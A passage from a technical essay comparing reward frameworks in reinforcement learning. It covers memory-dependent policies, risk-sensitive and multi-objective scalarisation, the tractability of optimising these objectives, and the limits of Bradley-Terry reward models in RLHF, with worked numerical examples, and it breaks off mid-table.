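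This argument is a weak objection to completeness. The axiom concerns one agent's preferences between outcomes, and a grasshopper does not have to decide whether its life is better than that of grass. Hamidi and Deacon also describe survival as a minimum standard that an organism either meets or fails. If all the outcomes that meet such a standard tie, the standard is complete, because it divides outcomes into two ranked classes.

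Their second argument is about the independence axiom. They accept that an agent with several drives can still have a scalar reward, since a fixed formula can combine hunger, thirst and temperature into one number. But they argue that a drive is often a limit to respect rather than a quantity to maximise, because crossing the limit can kill. Their example is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a survival budget. As with the factory, its best policy might be random, such as foraging half the time.

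A cap on the probability of death breaks independence, but lethal limits alone do not show that animals have such a cap. A lethal temperature limit applies to the body's actual temperature, not to an average over temperatures it might have had, so a utility that falls to 0 when the animal dies can represent the limit and still satisfy independence. To support their argument, Hamidi and Deacon would need evidence that animals keep the probability of death below a fixed level instead of trading small changes in that probability against food.

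## Whether the policy may use memory

Subramani and colleagues place outer combination of several rewards near the top of their diagram, above inner combination and reward machines. It ranks that high only because they limit the comparison to stationary policies. Much of its advantage disappears if agents can remember what they have done.

### Two policies with the same visits

Suppose an environment has one state and two actions, A and B, and the discount factor is 0.9. Under policy P, a new coin toss determines the action at every step. Under policy Q, a single coin toss at the start determines the action for all steps. Q needs memory because every later action must match the first.

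On average, both policies make 5 discounted visits to A and 5 to B. An expected return depends only on these visits, so P and Q have the same expected return on any reward, and every outer combination ranks them equally. Changing the discount factor does not help, because the two policies still have the same visits. A reward machine can separate them by paying 1 whenever the agent repeats its last action, and so can an LTL formula that requires the agent always to repeat it:

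| Policy | Visits to A and B | Reward machine | LTL formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, a toss at every step | 5 and 5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Q, a single toss | 5 and 5 | 9 | 1 |

Q earns nothing on the first step and 1 on every later step, so its discounted return is 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. P repeats itself half the time and earns half as much.

For stationary policies, outer combination could imitate a reward machine because its function f could compute the policy from the visits. That calculation gives the wrong policy for Q. Dividing the visits to A by all visits gives a probability of 0.5, which describes P, so f scores Q as if it were P.

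Every policy with memory has a stationary counterpart with the same discounted visits. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* gives the example of an agent that repeats an action a fixed number of times and then stops. If the number is three and the discount factor is 0.9, the stationary counterpart repeats the action with probability 0.788 at each step. It repeats the action exactly three times in only about 10% of its runs, and no stationary policy can do so in more than about 10.5%.

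### What changes in the comparison of frameworks

Subramani and colleagues show that all their negative results still hold when policies may use memory, because a framework that cannot produce some ranking of the stationary policies cannot produce a larger ranking that contains it. Many of the positive results also hold. Inner combination can still express every reward machine and every LTL formula, because it can give any score to any trajectory.

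Allowing policies to depend on history mainly weakens the ranking of occupancy measures. It can no longer express everything that a reward machine can, since a reward machine can give different amounts of reward to two policies with the same visits. The paper's table for history-dependent policies is incomplete, and all the gaps involve four frameworks that depend only on visits or expected returns. One open entry is whether outer combination of several rewards can express every reward machine. P and Q show that it can express neither every reward machine nor every LTL formula.

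Inner combination still cannot express the customs office's goal of searching each lorry with a probability of at least 50%. So once policies may use memory, inner and outer combination can each express something that the other cannot.

The paper should treat average reward more carefully, because some policies have no long-run average. Suppose A earns 1 and B earns 0, and an agent takes A once, B ten times, A a hundred times and so on. Its average reward swings between about 0.09 and 0.91 forever. A designer could score this policy by the lowest level to which its average keeps returning, about 0.09. The mirror-image policy, which starts with B, gets the same score. But an agent that tosses a coin at the start to choose between the two policies has an expected average of 0.5 at every step, so it scores 0.5. No function of trajectories can rank a mixture above two policies that tie, so inner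 combination cannot express every average-reward objective under this definition.

### Whether maximising the minimum needs memory

Skalse and Abate suggest an intuition for why Markov rewards cannot express rules such as maximising the minimum. Some stationary policy is always optimal for a Markov reward, whereas a policy may need memory to be optimal under these rules. In their example, one action gives a unit of the first reward and another gives a unit of the second, so the best choice may depend on how much of each the agent has already collected.

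This does not fit their own definition of the rule, which takes the minimum of the expected returns. Any policy with memory has the same visits as some stationary policy, so it has the same expected returns and the same minimum. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) states that this fact about visits also holds for infinite state spaces, and credits the proof to a 1988 paper by Borkar. In the example, which is the earlier one-state environment, the even mixture has expected returns of (5, 5). The two returns add up to 10 under every policy, so no policy, with or without memory, has a higher minimum.

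Memory does help if the agent cannot choose actions at random. A stationary policy must then take the same action forever, so the smaller of its two returns is 0. An agent with memory can instead always take the action that adds to the lower discounted total so far. After the step at time t, the two totals differ by at most 0.9ᵗ, so the gap shrinks to 0 and both returns are exactly 5.

Under inner combination, the same balancing policy scores 5, while tossing a coin at every step scores only about 4.1 because almost every run collects more of one reward than the other by chance. The remark is therefore right about inner combination and about deterministic agents, but the scalarisation theorem does not rely on it.

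### Caution depends on past earnings

Attitudes to risk are a more common reason for needing memory. In an example from Skalse and Abate, a designer prefers a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 or 0 with equal probability, even though the gamble averages 5.5. The square-root utility from earlier expresses this preference, because the safe policy scores √5 ≈ 2.24 and the gamble scores ½√11 ≈ 1.66.

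Skalse and Abate prove that the caution cannot be built into the reward itself when the discount factor is at least 0.5, because no second Markov reward has a return that is always the square root of the first's. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable sequences of states and actions in the same order, the return on one must equal the return on the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. This rules out square roots, logarithms and the other standard formulas for risk aversion.

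The difficulty is that a reward has to count for less when the agent has already received more. Suppose an agent can receive a reward of 9 on the first step and 10 on the second, with a discount factor of 0.9. Either reward alone gives a return of 9, whose square root is 3. Both together give 18, whose square root is 4.24. A Markov reward function that gives a return of 3 for either reward alone and 0 for neither has to give 6 for both, rather than 4.24.

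The best choice can also change with past earnings. An agent with nothing should take the certain 5. If it already has 25, and we ignore discounting, the safe option scores √30 ≈ 5.48 but the gamble averages (√36 + √25)/2 = 5.5, so the agent should gamble. If the agent is in the same state in both cases, it has to remember what it has earned to choose correctly.

Skalse and Abate are unsure whether their proof needs a discount factor of at least 0.5, but the result fails for some lower discount factors. One example has a single state, three actions and a discount factor of 0.1. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 order the trajectories the same way as rewards of 0, 1 and 3, because the first action where two trajectories differ outweighs all later ones. But always choosing the middle action gives half the highest return under the first set of rewards and a third under the second. Discount factors this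 low are rare in practice.

Memory also matters for copying an expert's attitude to risk. Imitation learning trains an agent on the expert's recorded behavior. Most methods match how often the expert takes each action in each state, which guarantees the same average return. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, aim to match the whole distribution of returns instead. They measure the error by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other.

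Policies P and Q show that an agent can match an expert's visits without matching its distribution of returns. Suppose A earns 1, B earns 0 and an episode lasts three steps. An expert who follows Q earns either 0 or 3. An agent that follows P matches the expert's visits and average return, 1.5, but earns 1 or 2 in three-quarters of its episodes, and the Wasserstein distance between the two return distributions is 0.75. Lazzati and Metelli prove that in some three-step environments every policy without a memory of past events is at least 0.5 away from the expert by this measure, even if it knows which step it is on.

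### Objectives with different discount factors

A weighted sum is the only combination of rewards that a single Markov reward can always express, provided the rewards share a discount factor. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows that a single Markov reward cannot always express the sum when the discount factors differ.

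In the paper's example, an agent chooses between work and play at every step. Work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, and play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5. The agent values a plan by adding the two discounted sums:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

On the first step, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3. On the second step, discounted back to the start, play is worth 0.25 and work 0.27, so the agent should switch to work and stay there. After five steps, the discount is 0.59 for work and 0.03 for play, so a unit of reward from work counts about 19 times as much as one from play.

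A stationary policy cannot play exactly once, because the state never changes. If the agent replans each day with the original weights, it always plays today and plans to work tomorrow, so it plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

No Markov reward fixes this. Suppose two futures are equally good for play but differ for work. Putting one more step before both shrinks the difference by a factor of 0.9, so the combined reward must also have a discount of 0.9. By the same reasoning, two futures that differ only for play require a discount of 0.5. Pitis generalizes this conflict into an impossibility theorem. It assumes that the individual and combined preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency, that every objective affects the combined preference, and that, as in Harsanyi's theorem, the combined preference is indifferent whenever every objective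 is. The result holds even if discounts may vary between transitions.

Letting the weights change over time fixes this. If the combined discount factor is 0.9, the weight on work stays at 1 while the weight on play is multiplied by 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 at every step, falling to 0.05 after five steps. The agent only has to store one extra number per objective. When the discounts are constant, as they are here, a step counter is enough.

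Pitis doubts that an agent should always stick to such a plan, because its first-day preferences would govern it forever, and suggests letting old weights fade. In a variant of the example, the agent gradually comes to value playing once every ten steps. An agent bound by its first plan plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.20 by its original standards. An agent that keeps 90% of the old weights at each step plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every ten steps. This is worth 3.11 by the same original standards, so respecting the later preference lowers the value only slightly.

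### Adding the record to the state

A defender of scalar reward can reasonably reply to most of these examples that the state leaves out something the agent needs to know. If the state includes the last action, an ordinary Markov reward of 1 for repeating it ranks Q above P. Adding a reward machine's state works the same way, and Corazza and colleagues point out that standard learning algorithms then apply.

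Memory enlarges the state space. A machine with five states turns a grid of 100 squares into an environment with up to 500 states. That increase is often manageable, but keeping a record of past rewards can add far more states. In an environment with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, there can be as many as 40⁹ different running totals, or about 260 trillion, if every history gives a different total.

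Lazzati and Metelli prove that an agent needs only the state, the step and the running total of rewards to match an expert's distribution of returns exactly. They then round the rewards so that there are fewer totals to track. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and is rounded to the nearest 0.01, about 1,000 totals are enough for ten steps, and the Wasserstein distance from the expert's distribution is at most 0.1. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similarly short record for objectives that score several attempts by the best one. Policies that know only the state, the step and the attempt number can be worse than the best policy with memory by a constant factor, so the paper also gives the agent two numbers that summarise its history.

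In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) work out when a running total of rewards, which they call the agent's stock, makes a scalar reward sufficient. After each step, the agent adds the new reward to its stock and divides the result by the discount factor to keep past rewards on the same scale as future ones.

Suppose the designer wants to maximise the average of f(return), where f(0) = 0. The method works if shrinking a return by the discount factor γ always shrinks f by some fixed factor α, so that f(γx) = α f(x). The agent then receives a scalar reward of

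α f(new stock) − f(old stock)

and discounts it by α instead of γ. With a discount factor of 0.9, the square root passes this test because √(0.9x) = 0.949√x.

In the earlier example, the payment of 9 raises the stock from 0 to 10 and earns a reward of 0.949 × √10 = 3. The payment of 10 then raises the stock to 22.2 and earns a reward of 1.31, or 1.24 when discounted to the start. The rewards add up to 4.24, the correct total of √18. If the agent had earned nothing on the first step, the payment of 10 would have earned a reward of 3.16. The reward can now depend on past earnings because the state includes them.

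The stock can also hold several totals. The minimum of two returns passes the test with α = 0.9, so a single scalar reward can express the inner version of maximising the minimum. Ávila Pires and colleagues guarantee the conversion for the square root only when episodes have a limited length, because the square root's slope is infinite at 0. An exponential utility fails the test at any discount factor below 1, but adding a step counter to the state fixes this when episodes have a limited length.

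Skalse and Abate discuss the special case of a tree-shaped environment, where each state contains a full record of the path to it because only one path leads there. A designer can then choose a Markov reward whose return is any function of the original return. Skalse and Abate object that this requires detailed knowledge of the environment and that the reward would not work in other environments. The objection is weaker against using a running total of rewards, because the agent can compute the total from the rewards it receives without knowing any transition probabilities.

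Even with memory, some goals cannot be expressed as a scalar reward. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that if an objective is not an average of scores for individual returns, no scalar reward reproduces it, even when the state includes the stock. In one of their examples, a policy scores 1 if it is certain to avoid a negative return and 0 otherwise, so a 1% chance of a loss is as bad as a certain loss. The customs office's goal cannot be expressed as a scalar reward for the same reason, even with a complete record.

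Outer combination also benefits from a larger state. Once the state includes the last action, P and Q have different visits, so outer combination can rank one above the other. It can still express the customs office's goal. Therefore, when both sides have the same memory, the examples about repetition, past earnings and unequal discounts no longer separate them. They still differ on whether a policy's score may depend on probabilities in a way that no average over trajectories can match.

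## Whether the more expressive objectives can be optimised

Scores that depend on probabilities are useful only if an algorithm can find a policy that does well on them. Subramani and colleagues doubt that algorithms can do this for the most expressive frameworks, and add that restricting a framework to make it practical may also make it less expressive. How hard an outer combination is to optimise depends mainly on the shape of f and the number of rewards.

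### How many rewards the constructions need

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) prove in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that occupancy measures over state-action pairs lie in a space with |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. In the earlier environment with 10 states and 4 actions, 30 rewards are therefore enough, whereas one reward per transition would mean 400. For the cleaning robot, the space has 2 dimensions, which is why its four policies form a flat rectangle.

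A computer can easily store 30 expected returns, but it can't store a table of an arbitrary function f of them. Even with only ten values for each return, the table would have 10³⁰ entries. An algorithm therefore needs f to have some structure that lets it find good policies without checking every combination of returns.

### What linear weights can find

A weighted sum is the simplest case because ordinary RL can maximise it. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that many multi-objective algorithms still rely on weighted sums, including some that look different. Varying the weights produces different policies, which would ideally include every Pareto-optimal policy (one that no other policy Pareto-dominates). The expected returns of the Pareto-optimal policies form the trade-off front.

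Suppose an agent has three deterministic policies, with expected returns of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), and cannot randomise. With weights w and 1 − w on the two objectives, the policies score 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). The first or third policy always scores at least 5, so the middle one is never the best under any weights, even though it is Pareto optimal. The front is non-convex because (4, 4) lies below the line joining the other two points.

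Allowing policies to randomise removes the dent, because a coin toss between the outer policies has expected returns of (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both objectives. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that the expected returns of all randomising policies form a convex polytope (a polygon when there are two objectives). Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises some weighted sum of the objectives.

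However, other policies may maximise the same sum. Suppose the middle policy has expected returns of (6, 6) instead. It is uniquely optimal when the first weight is between 0.4 and 0.6. A mixture with expected returns of (3, 8) lies on the straight edge between (0, 10) and (6, 6). At a first weight of 0.4 it ties with both ends, and at any other weight one of the ends has a higher sum. Only the corners can be uniquely optimal for some choice of weights, and deterministic policies reach these corners, as *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) notes for episodes of fixed length.

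Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026) use linear weights in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* and point out that these weights can reach any point on the front. That is a good reason to use them if any policy on an edge will do, but it does not help a designer who wants (3, 8) in particular.

Chebyshev scalarisation, which Qiu and colleagues recommend, can select a particular point on an edge. It multiplies each objective's shortfall from its best possible expected return by a weight, then minimises the largest weighted shortfall. With equal weights of 0.5, policies with expected returns (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) score 5, 3 and 5, so it selects the middle one. If the agent can mix the two outer policies, weights of 0.3 and 0.7 select (3, 7), where both weighted shortfalls are 2.1.

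Qiu and colleagues give a learning algorithm for this objective that needs about four times as many episodes to halve its error. The algorithm works only for randomising policies, and they leave open how to learn deterministic ones efficiently.

### A 2025 comparison of scalarisation methods

*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) tested these ideas on Deep Sea Treasure, a grid in which a submarine receives a reward of −1 for each step and the more valuable treasures are further away. The problem has ten Pareto-optimal solutions, one for each treasure, and its Pareto front has concave regions.

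One version of Q-learning used linear weights and another used Chebyshev scalarisation, each trained for 400,000 steps at each of 11 weight settings. The comparison also included Pareto Q-learning, which needs no weights because it learns many trade-offs in a single run. The table gives averages over ten trials. Hypervolume is the area of return vectors that the solutions match or beat, measured from a fixed reference point.

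| Method | Solutions found | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Linear weights | 2 | 777.7 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.8 |
| Complete front | 10 | 801.8 |

Linear weights found only the two ends of the Pareto front, with discounted returns of (1, −1) and (18.61, −8.64), but these two solutions cover 97% of the hypervolume. The failure is also less serious if the submarine can randomise. One of the solutions that linear weights missed has returns of (6.78, −7.46). A submarine that heads for the far treasure with probability 0.33 and the near one otherwise collects the same treasure on average, with an average time penalty of 3.5 instead of 7.46.

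Because the front curves inwards along its whole length, some mixture of the two ends also beats each of the other missed solutions on average. The missed solutions matter only if the submarine cannot randomise or if the designer cares about the result of each dive rather than the average.

In principle, Chebyshev scalarisation can select all ten solutions, but it found only three. This is probably because this version of Q-learning applies the Chebyshev formula at every step, to the estimated future returns of each action. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) explains that the Bellman equation assumes that returns add up over time, which they no longer do after a non-linear function is applied. Shah and Jeewa also note that the method is not guaranteed to reach a Pareto-optimal solution. Both scalarised versions found some solutions during training and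 later lost them.

The second environment, Four-Room, has three objectives and an unknown Pareto front. With 64 weight settings, linear weights achieved a better hypervolume than Chebyshev scalarisation (71.4 against 49). The paper reports 12 solutions for linear weights and 9 for Chebyshev in its table, but 14 and 11 in its text. Shah and Jeewa recommend methods that learn all the trade-offs in one run, but they could not run Pareto Q-learning here because the table it stores would have been too large.

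### Concave objectives

A function is concave if its value at an average of points is never lower than the average of its values at those points. The minimum, the square root and entropy are all concave. Maximising a concave function of the occupancy measure is the convex RL problem described earlier with the sign reversed. It is much easier than the general problem because the objective is concave and the occupancy measures form a convex set, so if no small change to an occupancy measure improves the objective, that measure is optimal.

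Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, show that any algorithm for ordinary RL can solve such problems if it runs repeatedly with changing rewards. For a function of several expected returns, one version works as follows:

1. Start with any policy and compute its expected returns.
2. Average the expected returns of all the policies so far, and compute the slope of the objective at that average with respect to each return.
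3. Use the slopes as weights, which turns the several rewards into a single Markov reward.
4. Find the best policy for that reward with ordinary RL, add it to the list and go back to step 2.
5. After enough rounds, stop and output the average of the policies. The agent can pick one of them at random at the start of each run, or use the stationary policy with the same average visits.

Suppose an environment has one state, and action A earns 1 on the first reward while action B earns 0.5 on the second. The discount factor is 0.9 and the objective is √J₁ + √J₂. The algorithm starts with an even mixture of A and B, which has expected returns of J₁ = 5 and J₂ = 2.5. The slope of √J₁ at 5 is 1/(2√5) = 0.224, so A is worth 0.224 in the first round. The slope of √J₂ at 2.5 is 0.316, so B is worth 0.5 × 0.316 = 0.158.

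| Round | Average returns so far | Reward for A | Reward for B | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 2.5) | 0.224 | 0.158 | Always A |
| 2 | (7.5, 1.25) | 0.183 | 0.224 | Always B |
| 3 | (5, 2.5) | 0.224 | 0.158 | Always A |
| 4 | (6.25, 1.875) | 0.200 | 0.183 | Always A |
| 5 | (7, 1.5) | 0.189 | 0.204 | Always B |

After seven rounds, the average policy scores 3.872. The best possible score is 3.873, which the agent gets by choosing A two-thirds of the time. Always choosing A scores only 3.16 and always choosing B scores 2.24, so the individual policies that the algorithm finds along the way score well below the average policy.

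Zahavy and colleagues prove that the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K after K rounds, so guaranteeing a tenth of the error takes 100 times as many rounds. Their proof assumes that the slopes stay bounded, and the square root's slope is bounded except near zero. The learner receives a single number at each step, as a defender of scalar reward would want, but that number changes from round to round and depends on earlier policies.

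A similar method can maximise the minimum of several expected returns. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) searches for the weights that make the best achievable weighted sum as low as possible. In the earlier environment, where A earns (1, 0) and B earns (0, 1), the best weighted sum with weights w and 1 − w is the larger of 10w and 10(1 − w). Its lowest value is 5, at w = 0.5, and this is also the best possible minimum. But every policy ties at those weights, so the algorithm still has to find a mixture of A and B with an expected return of 5 on each objective.

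### Learning from samples

The guarantees are strongest when the environment is small and its transition probabilities are known. For this case, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a method that can optimise the occupancy measure directly and is guaranteed to converge to the best solution overall. In the general case, the method has to adjust the parameters of a policy, such as the weights of a neural network. The problem is no longer convex in those parameters, so the method is guaranteed to converge only to a point where small changes bring no improvement.

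Sampling causes another difficulty. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) points out that outer objectives usually have no unbiased gradient estimates from individual samples. Suppose a policy returns 0 or 10 with equal probability and the objective is the square root of its expected return, which is √5 ≈ 2.24. Averaging the square roots of the individual returns gives 1.58, which is the value of the inner combination. Averaging the returns in pairs before taking the square root gives 1.91 on average. Larger batches come closer, but the estimate from any finite batch is still too low on average.

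GX-Chen and colleagues avoid this problem for single-response tasks, as in much language-model training. Their method samples several responses and a random reward function, then counts only the best response under that reward. If two reward functions are equally likely, and one gives a score of 1 only for response A and the other only for response B, two samples from an even mixture of A and B score 0.75 on average, while always choosing A scores 0.5. Randomising therefore scores higher under this objective, and ordinary sampling gives unbiased gradients.

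*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) extends the guarantees for concave objectives to environments with too many states to list. It assumes that the transition probabilities are a linear function of known features of states and actions. If the algorithm collects new data for every policy, halving the error takes about 16 times as many trajectories. If it reuses old data, halving the error takes about four times as many, as in ordinary RL, but a further error remains that depends on the class of policies.

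These guarantees do not cover every concave combination of expected returns. Lin and colleagues require that the objective be a sum over time steps and that its slope for each state-action pair depend only on visits to that pair or a limited number of others. Entropy and matching an expert's visits meet these conditions. In a long episode, √J₁ + √J₂ does not, because its slopes depend on all the rewards the agent earns in the episode.

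### Constraints and priorities

Constrained problems are among the easiest to optimise, because linear programming solves them exactly when the transition probabilities are known. The unknowns are the entries of the occupancy measure, and linear equations keep the visits consistent with the transition probabilities. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives this formulation for episodes of fixed length. A discounted problem with 10 states and 4 actions has 40 unknowns, 10 equations and one inequality per constraint. In the linear program of Abel and colleagues, by contrast, the policies are given and the rewards are the unknowns.

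For the factory in the earlier example, the program's variable is x, the probability of using the dirty process. Maximising the profit, x, while keeping emissions, 2x, at or below 1 tonne gives x = 0.5. A factory that has to learn from experience can put a price on emissions, raising it when average emissions exceed the limit and lowering it when they are below. The price settles around 0.5 per tonne, where the two processes are equally good, and the average policy approaches the same mixture. Zahavy and colleagues treat constrained problems as a case of their general method.

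Two linear programs can find the best policy under a lexicographic rule. The first maximises the first expected return, and the second maximises the second return while holding the first at its maximum. Maximising a weighted sum also finds this policy if the first weight is large enough, because the polytope of expected returns has finitely many corners. Finding the best policy is therefore no harder than ordinary RL, even though no function can reproduce the whole lexicographic ranking.

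The designer may not know how large the weight must be, and when the agent estimates its returns, its estimates of tied returns are rarely exactly equal. Thresholds help with ties by treating an objective as satisfied once it reaches a set level. *gTLO* (2022) uses a thresholded lexicographic rule with deep neural networks.

### Objectives that are not concave

Requiring a concave objective rules out some goals, including part of what the cleaning robot's owner wants. Suppose a policy's score is −|x − 5|, where x is its discounted number of uses of B. This function is concave, and it correctly ranks AB and BA (−0.26) above AA and BB (−5). But choosing at random in both rooms scores 0, so the robot would learn to do that instead.

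No concave objective can rank both AB and BA above the random policy. The random policy's occupancy measure is halfway between theirs, so its score must be at least the average of their scores. The owner needs an objective that is not concave, such as the absolute value of one expected return.

That objective is still easy to optimise because it uses only one reward. Solving two ordinary RL problems gives the highest and lowest expected returns, which are 10 and −10 for the robot. Mixing the two policies gives every expected return in between, so the designer only has to search that range for the one that maximises f.

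With several rewards, the achievable expected returns form a polytope. Trying 100 values for each expected return takes 10,000 checks with two rewards, a million with three and 10⁶⁰ with thirty. Even then, the search could miss the best value if f changes sharply between the points checked.

Following the gradient is faster but can lead to the wrong policy. Suppose the expected return J can be anything from −10 to 10, and the objective f(J) equals J when J is positive and −2J when J is negative. An algorithm that follows the gradient from J = 1 ends at J = 10 and scores 10, although J = −10 would score 20. Zahavy and colleagues' method can still run on such objectives, but it guarantees only an upper and a lower bound on the best score.

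Maximising the number of satisfied thresholds falls between these cases. One linear program can check whether any policy meets all the thresholds in a given subset, so checking every subset takes 8 programs for three thresholds and about a million for twenty.

### When no best policy exists

Some objectives have no best policy for an algorithm to find. *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, 2024) gives an example with one choice between rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1). A policy's score is 1/|J₁ − J₂|, where J₁ and J₂ are its expected returns on the two objectives, or 0 if they are equal. Choosing the first option with probability 0.49 scores 50, and a probability of 0.499 scores 500. At exactly 0.5, the score drops to 0. Any other probability can be improved by moving it closer to 0.5, so no policy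 is best.

If f is continuous, a best policy provably exists from any given state of a finite environment. Continuity is not necessary, since lexicographic rules, which are not continuous, also have best policies.

Even when f is smooth, there may be no policy that is best from every state. In another of their examples, an agent first earns (1, 0) and then chooses between (2, 20) and (3, 1). The score is √(J₁² + 1) + J₂/20, with no discounting. From the start, the totals are (3, 20) and (4, 1), which score 4.16 and 4.17, so the agent should plan to choose the second option. When it reaches the choice, the remaining returns score 3.24 and 3.21, so the first option scores higher from that state.

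Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that some policy is best from every state if f is an increasing function of a weighted sum plus a constant. But such an f ranks policies exactly as a single Markov reward does, so the guarantee covers none of the additional rankings that several rewards can express. For other choices of f, the designer can still ask for the policy that is best from the starting state, provided the agent keeps to its original plan.

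### The cost of reward machines and temporal logic

Optimising for a reward machine requires solving only one ordinary RL problem, but in a larger environment that includes the machine's state. With 5 machine states, 10 environment states and 4 actions, the linear program has up to 200 unknowns instead of 40. Optimising a concave outer combination keeps the number of unknowns at 40 but may take many rounds of RL.

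The machine can become very large. The one described earlier, which checks that an agent has used every action, needs 2ⁿ states for n actions, or 8 states for three actions and about a million for twenty, although the LTL formula grows by only one term per action. An LTL objective has a similar problem when the transition probabilities are known, because an algorithm typically converts the formula into an automaton first.

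Learning to optimise an LTL objective from experience can be much harder. Suppose a robot can take one of two routes. It never falls on the first, and falls with probability 0.00001 at each step on the second. After 10,000 steps on each, there is a 90% chance that it has not fallen on either. The formula "the robot never falls" gives the first route a score of 1 and the second a score of 0. However many trials the designer chooses in advance, a small enough risk can go undetected. A discounted reward machine avoids this difficulty because it gives the two routes almost the same score, so choosing the wrong one lowers the score only slightly.

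Outer combination has the same difficulty if f is discontinuous. If a customs office estimates its search probability from 1,000 lorries, the estimate has a typical error of about 0.016, so the office cannot reliably distinguish a probability of 0.499, which scores 0, from 0.5, which scores 1. The earlier alternative, the smaller of the expected return and 0.5, is concave, and an error of this size barely changes its value. However, it ranks policies below the threshold by their expected return, while the original objective scores them all 0.

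## What the limits mean for learning goals from people

A designer often cannot write down a reward for a quality such as helpfulness, so many systems learn one from people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies use to train language models, raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns from these choices to score responses, and RL then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. The developer chooses the format of the reward before collecting any judgements, and usually chooses a single number.

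### Fitting one score to comparisons

The most common way to train a reward model, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians developed in the 1950s for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the model predicts that a rater prefers A with probability

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

A gap of 0 between the scores gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 4 gives 98%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences. If 73 of 100 raters prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap is ln(73/27), or about 1.

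The model builds in several assumptions about preferences:

- Raters can compare any two responses. The basic version has no answer for "equally good" or "I can't compare these".
- Gaps add up. If 73% of raters prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, then 88% must prefer A to C.
- All raters share the same scores, and any disagreement is noise. Some versions give each rater a reliability number, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a rater may be reliable on some prompts and unreliable on others.
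- The more often raters choose a response, the better it is.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that DPO makes the same assumptions, because it replaces the explicit score with an implicit one.

Some of the limits on Markov rewards matter less for language models. A language model's state contains all the text so far, so a score for the finished response is a Markov reward even if it depends on every word. RLHF also usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model, which makes the full objective a regularised reward. But the part that represents people's preferences is still one score per response, averaged over prompts and sampled responses.

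### What one score hides

Suppose three raters compare responses A and B. Two prefer A by 2, and the third strongly objects to A and prefers B by 6. They choose A 88%, 88% and 0.2% of the time, so A wins 59% of the comparisons. A single score fitted to their pooled answers puts A ahead by 0.36, although the raters prefer B by 0.67 on average.

More comparisons of this kind would not reveal the mistake, because three raters who all preferred A by 0.36 would produce the same win rate. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this ambiguity arises whenever the choice probability is not a linear function of the gap.

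The majority preferences of three raters can also form a cycle. If they rank three responses ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best-fitting reward gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts that 50% of raters will prefer A to B, when the true figure is 67%, and it is wrong by the same amount on the other two pairs. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that no single reward can represent such a cycle. Using several rewards and a function to combine them would not help, because all seventeen frameworks compared earlier produce transitive rankings. Nash learning from human feedback avoids the problem by looking for a policy that no other policy beats in a majority of comparisons. In this example, that policy would choose each response a third of the time.

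Even without a cycle, the fitted scores can contradict a majority preference. Suppose three raters rank the responses ABC and two rank them BCA. Three of the five prefer A to B, but the fitted scores are 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. B scores highest because all five raters prefer it to C, but only three prefer A to C. Without C in the data, A would score 0.41 higher than B.

Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, Bradley-Terry fitting ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average share of raters who prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. This favours compromises over responses that divide people. It also makes the scores depend on which alternatives are in the data, so adding paraphrases of a weak response can change which of the others ranks first.

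A fitted score can hide a priority as well. Suppose raters put safety before helpfulness, and their choices fit these scores:

| Response | Fitted score |
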